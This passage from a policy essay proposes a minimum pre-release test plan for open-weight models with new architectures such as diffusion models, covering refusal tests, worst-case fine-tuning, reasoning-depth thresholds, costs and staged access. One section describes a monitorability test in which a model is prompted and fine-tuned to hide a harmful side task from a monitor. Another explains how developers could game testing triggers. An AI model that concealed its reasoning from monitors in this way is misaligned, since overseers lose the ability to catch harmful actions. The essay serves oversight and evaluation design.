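| Feeds its internal state back for 1,000 steps | 3.9 million | 1,000 times the original |

Most ordinary design changes barely affect the figure, while hidden reasoning multiplies it. Sheffield and colleagues consider one exception, the high depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a flaw in their definition because it comes from long chains of very small calculations. They think another, the extra depth of Kimi K3, which uses DeltaNet layers, is a real if moderate concern.

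Whether a model exceeded a fixed legal threshold would also depend on how its depth was calculated. Sheffield and colleagues report that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, but Engels and colleagues, using another program, calculated an upper bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4. A threshold of 20,000 would cover Gemma 4 under the second method but not the first. Sheffield and colleagues recommend stating a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated in the same way. A rule could do the same and require monitorability tests when a model's depth is, say, twice that of the reference model.

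A model's depth should not determine whether it needs refusal tests. A requirement based on depth alone would exempt LLaDA and Dream, on which researchers have demonstrated the worst refusal failures. Sheffield and colleagues count both models as shallow because only tokens pass between their steps, and they count DiffusionGemma as deep.

### How developers could game each trigger

If the rule listed the architectures it covers, a developer could avoid it by relabeling a model. Because DiffusionGemma's weights also run in the Gemma 4 program, a company in Google's position could present such a model as an ordinary transformer with an unusual sampler. The rule should therefore cover every mode the weights support, whatever the developer calls the model.

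A capability floor gives developers a reason to test their models in ways that produce low scores. Suppose the floor were 75 per cent on AIME 2026. DiffusionGemma would fall below it in diffusion mode, where it scores 69.1 per cent, but above it when writing from left to right, where it scores 84.2 per cent. A developer should have to use the model's highest score in any mode.

If a testing requirement depends on how much a model differs from an earlier one, a company could avoid it by making a large change in ten small steps and comparing each model only with the one before. Comparing every new model with the last fully assessed one prevents this. A company could also falsely claim that its model was derived from a tested one. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that check whether two sets of weights came from separate training runs. These tests take little compute for a single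 pair of models, but they are less reliable when someone has deliberately hidden a model's origin.

Even a mathematical definition needs human judgement. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a model that converts its internal state into a long block of text and back at every step. It would appear to reason in language, but its training would have turned the words into a code. Under their rule, this model counts as deep, but a person can only see why by examining how the developer trained it.

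In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, the participant who wanted an agreement on architecture as well as tests argues that tests alone would make models look safer than they are. The same reasoning supports combining triggers for open-weight releases. The differences from a reference model would determine which tests a developer runs, and the capability floor would determine how much effort to put into them. A weak diffusion model would still need a short refusal test, but not a costly study of weapons risk.

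### A minimum test plan

The plan below is a synthesis of published proposals, and no organisation has endorsed it as a whole.

| Part | What the developer does before release |
|---|---|
| Modes and settings | Repeats the refusal tests in every generation mode the weights support, with the recommended sampler and a few extreme settings |
| New inputs | Tests refusals, or resistance to hijacking, on whatever the architecture newly allows |
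| Worst-case capability | Removes the refusals, trains the model for harm with a method that suits its design, and reports the highest score in any mode |
| Monitorability | Reports opaque serial depth as a multiple of the reference model's and, if it is much higher, tests whether a monitor can follow the reasoning |
| Untested matters | Publishes a list of the modes, settings, inputs and risks it did not test |

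The EU's Code supports the first part in general terms. Its examples of rigorous evaluation include large enough samples and repeated tests under different conditions.

Developers could finish this part without testing every combination of settings, provided they report the numbers honestly. If testers send 1,000 different requests and get no harmful answers, the true rate of harmful answers to requests of that kind is probably below 0.3 per cent. The worst result from many settings is harder to interpret, because it may be high by chance. If the true rate is 2 per cent in each of 12 settings and testers send 200 requests in each, at least one setting will show 3.5 per cent or more about three times in four. Testers should therefore retest the worst setting with new requests before they publish its score.

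The worst-case test follows the method OpenAI used for gpt-oss, adapted to the way the model generates text. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from FAR.AI, proposes that companies report dangerous-capability results both with and without safeguards. A business could then compare the two results to see how much it depends on the model's refusals.

Redwood describes how the monitorability test could work. Testers give the model an ordinary task together with a harmful side task and check whether a monitor reading its reasoning catches the side task. They first tell the model to avoid detection, then improve the instructions, and finally fine-tune the model to hide what it is doing. This would fill a gap left by the DiffusionGemma study, which could not make a comparison on the questions closest to deception.

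### Three releases under the plan

Open-weight models with new architectures include those converted from a model that has already been tested, like DiffusionGemma; diffusion models with 8 billion parameters that a university trained from scratch, like LLaDA; and hybrids as large as Nemotron 3 Ultra that generate text from left to right.

| Part | Converted diffusion model | University diffusion model | Large hybrid |
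|---|---|---|---|
| Modes and settings | Much: four modes and several samplers | Little: three samplers, with short and long answers | Nothing beyond ordinary tests |
| New inputs | Much | Little: a shared public test set | Little: text that causes forgetting, and very long documents |
| Worst-case capability | Little, if the parent's test was thorough | Nothing, if the model is far below the floor | Much |
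| Monitorability | Much | Nothing beyond reporting depth | Little, unless its depth is unusually high |
| Untested matters | A full list | A short list | A full list |

The developer of the converted model can reuse the parent model's results on knowledge of weapons, but not those that depend on tools or repeated attempts. If the parent never had a worst-case test and the converted model is above the floor, the developer has to run the whole test.

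The plan deliberately requires very little of the university. A base model with no refusal training has no refusals to measure, and its developers need only state this. If the same group later scaled the design to 100 billion parameters and the result approached the best open-weight models, the group would also have to run a worst-case test, and it might need outside help to do so.

By contrast, the large hybrid's architecture adds about two kinds of test, both concerned with memory, while its strength calls for the most expensive part of the plan. A rule based only on whether a model was "novel" would direct the developer's effort to the wrong tests.

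### What the tests would cost

Running the model would cost little compared with the rest of the testing. At DiffusionGemma's published speeds, sending 1,000 requests three times each in all four modes would take about 28 hours on one H100 processor. Testing four extra samplers in the two diffusion modes would add about 11 hours, or more if the samplers used many passes. At $4 an hour, the price O'Brien and colleagues assumed, the 39 hours would cost about $160.

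Finding new attacks costs more. *AgenticRed* (2026) reports that one five-day run of its automated red-teaming system cost $500 to $1,000, mostly for processors. The system attacked models that generate text from left to right, so someone would have to adapt it to inputs that only diffusion models accept.

*Risky-Bench* (2026) estimates that running about 1,000 safety tasks on a model that acts as an agent costs $50 to $500. This looks too low for the more expensive models, since the paper's own token counts and prices imply costs of up to $1,050. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of about $800 to test an agent's abilities on eight benchmarks.

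| Task for the converted model | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Refusal requests in four modes, with extra samplers | $160 |
| Automated search for attacks, once in each writing order | $1,000–2,000 |
| Agent safety tasks | $50–1,050 |
| Eight ability benchmarks, once in each writing order | $1,600 |
| Total before judging, monitorability tests and staff | About $2,800–4,800 |

The university would need perhaps $100 of processor time and one automated search, for a total of about $1,100 at most, or roughly 1 per cent of the $100,000 training budget imagined earlier. Staff time would cost more than the computing, so a shared test set matters. Without one, every group would have to write its own tests and would face something like the $50,000 fixed cost in that example.

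These prices vary widely between models. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that one hacking benchmark cost $197 on GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1. One pass of a long software benchmark can cost more than $2,200, according to *EarlyEval* (2026). *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the overall cost of benchmarking has stayed level or risen even as models have become cheaper to run, and warns that this strains small academic groups.

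A worst-case test has no standard price. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $136 in computing, whereas OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget. Realistic hacking tests can also require secret information, such as previously unknown software flaws. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), an evaluator named Canal says one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and that rival buyers include the Russian and North Korean governments. Only developers of strong models should have to pay costs like these.

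### Who should run the tests

The developer should run the refusal tests, since it can still retrain the model. If it publishes its requests, sampler settings and judge, anyone can rerun the tests on the open weights from the day of release and expose a false report. A regulator could then punish false statements without inspecting every model in advance. But some requests would have to stay private so that developers couldn't train on them. Casper and colleagues add that some major open-weight developers don't consistently offer legal protection to people who test their safeguards in good faith, and a rule could require it.

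This check comes too late for a worst-case test, since a dangerous model would already have been released because of a false result, so outside evaluators should review that test beforehand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous outside verification based on deep, secure access to a company's systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) is more cautious, and would base the use of outside assessors on factors such as how close the model is to a dangerous threshold and what expertise the company already has. For small diffusion models, both views could lead to reserving outside review for stronger models.

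There may not be enough outside evaluators to do this testing. Axios reports that they are struggling to keep up, and that some want to test models during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a model can cause damage inside the company that built it. Release is still the decisive point for open weights, but testing during training would also let a developer abandon a bad design before spending more money on it.

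Government institutes could maintain the shared test sets, keep the private requests and review worst-case tests that involve classified knowledge. CFG wants the institutes to document their test methods clearly, and suggests that the EU AI Office's network of evaluators write frameworks for open-weight models.

Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face could take a simpler step by asking developers for the statement of what has not been tested when they upload a model, and displaying it beside the download button. Platforms couldn't realistically run worst-case tests. Casper and colleagues note that platforms already struggle to find models that break their content rules, and that the number and variety of models make testing at scale difficult. A developer refused by one platform could also upload the weights elsewhere.

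### Whether staged access helps

When access to a new architecture is staged, the kind of access matters as much as how long it lasts. For a diffusion model, a useful first stage would let researchers change the sampler, read the drafts, try the unusual inputs and fine-tune the model, all on the developer's servers.

Casper and colleagues discuss technical ways to give people part of a model. In split deployment, users run some layers and the developer keeps the rest, so the two computers must communicate on every pass. An autoregressive model would need 256 exchanges to write 256 tokens, while DiffusionGemma would need about 12. But each exchange would cover the whole canvas, so the total data would be about 12 times greater. Attackers might also reconstruct the missing layers. Another idea is to run an encrypted model, but existing systems handle only tens of millions of parameters, far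 fewer than any model discussed here has.

A fixed period of a few weeks seems reasonable for a model near the capability floor. Thinking Machines Lab warns that stages must move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. The developer should also say in advance which findings would delay release, because otherwise staging only slows the release down. For a weak model from a university, an optional early copy for a few outside researchers would be enough.

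### Developers in different countries

Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a transformer, a German company converts it to a diffusion model, and an American platform hosts the result. The duty to test should fall on whoever changed the architecture, in this case the German company, because the laboratory could not have tested a version that did not yet exist. Someone who later fine-tunes the model for radiology reports would not have to repeat the architecture tests.

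If the laboratory did the conversion itself, European and American regulators would have to rely on controlling access to their markets, for example by requiring companies that sell services based on the model to provide the test results. Countries could also accept one another's results, and open weights make this easier because each government can rerun the tests.

CFG hopes for international standards but considers formal bodies such as ISO too slow for AI. In 2025 it noted that national institutes had different priorities. Singapore's, for instance, seemed more interested in applications than in the most advanced models. For monitorability, Delaney and colleagues think the right form of coordination depends on the "monitorability tax", which is what a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable. Companies may keep a voluntary agreement if the tax is small. A large tax would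 give a real advantage to any country that stays outside, and a domestic rule could push development there.

### What each side could accept

The table sets out what supporters of each position could accept without giving up their main argument, and what they would probably still reject.

| Design choice | Architecture-specific testing | Capability testing | Early release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference decides the tests, capability decides the effort | Accept; reject a complete exemption for weak models | Accept the scaling; reject novelty as a sign of danger | Accept if weak models need only cheap tests; reject a list that covers every hybrid |
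| Refusal tests for new modes and inputs | Accept; reject testing one sampler only | Accept to protect ordinary users; reject as proof that weights are safe to publish | Accept with a free shared test set; reject a pass mark |
| Worst-case test near the frontier | Accept; reject as a substitute for refusal tests | Accept; reject a parent's result where generation affects ability | Accept if the model could add danger; reject for weaker models |
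| Monitorability test for deep models | Accept; reject depth alone as evidence of safety | Accept for capable models; reject as a measure of misuse | Accept; reject delaying weak models for it |
| List of untested matters | Accept; reject as sufficient | Accept; reject as sufficient for a strong model | Accept; reject penalties for honest gaps |
| Outside review of strong models | Accept; reject reviewers without expertise in the design | Accept; reject review without the weights | Accept; reject a closed panel as the only reviewers |
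| Short staged release | Accept; reject access that hides the sampler | Accept; reject automatic release at the end | Accept near the frontier; reject open-ended delays |
| Same duties for foreign models sold locally | Accept; reject exemptions for imports | Accept; reject different danger thresholds by country | Accept equal treatment; reject bans on downloading |

A pass mark for refusals would be the hardest point to negotiate. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* illustrates possible limits of 60 per cent accuracy on dangerous knowledge and 20 per cent compliance with harmful requests, but FAR.AI chose both numbers arbitrarily. Published scores for one attack on Dream range from 5 to 99 per cent, so the same model could pass or fail a 20 per cent limit depending on who tested it. Until testers agree on requests, samplers and judges, a rule could require developers to publish refusal results and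 let only the worst-case capability test block a release. Supporters of architecture-specific tests would have to give up blocking models for poor refusals alone, but businesses would know about the weakness before they built on it.
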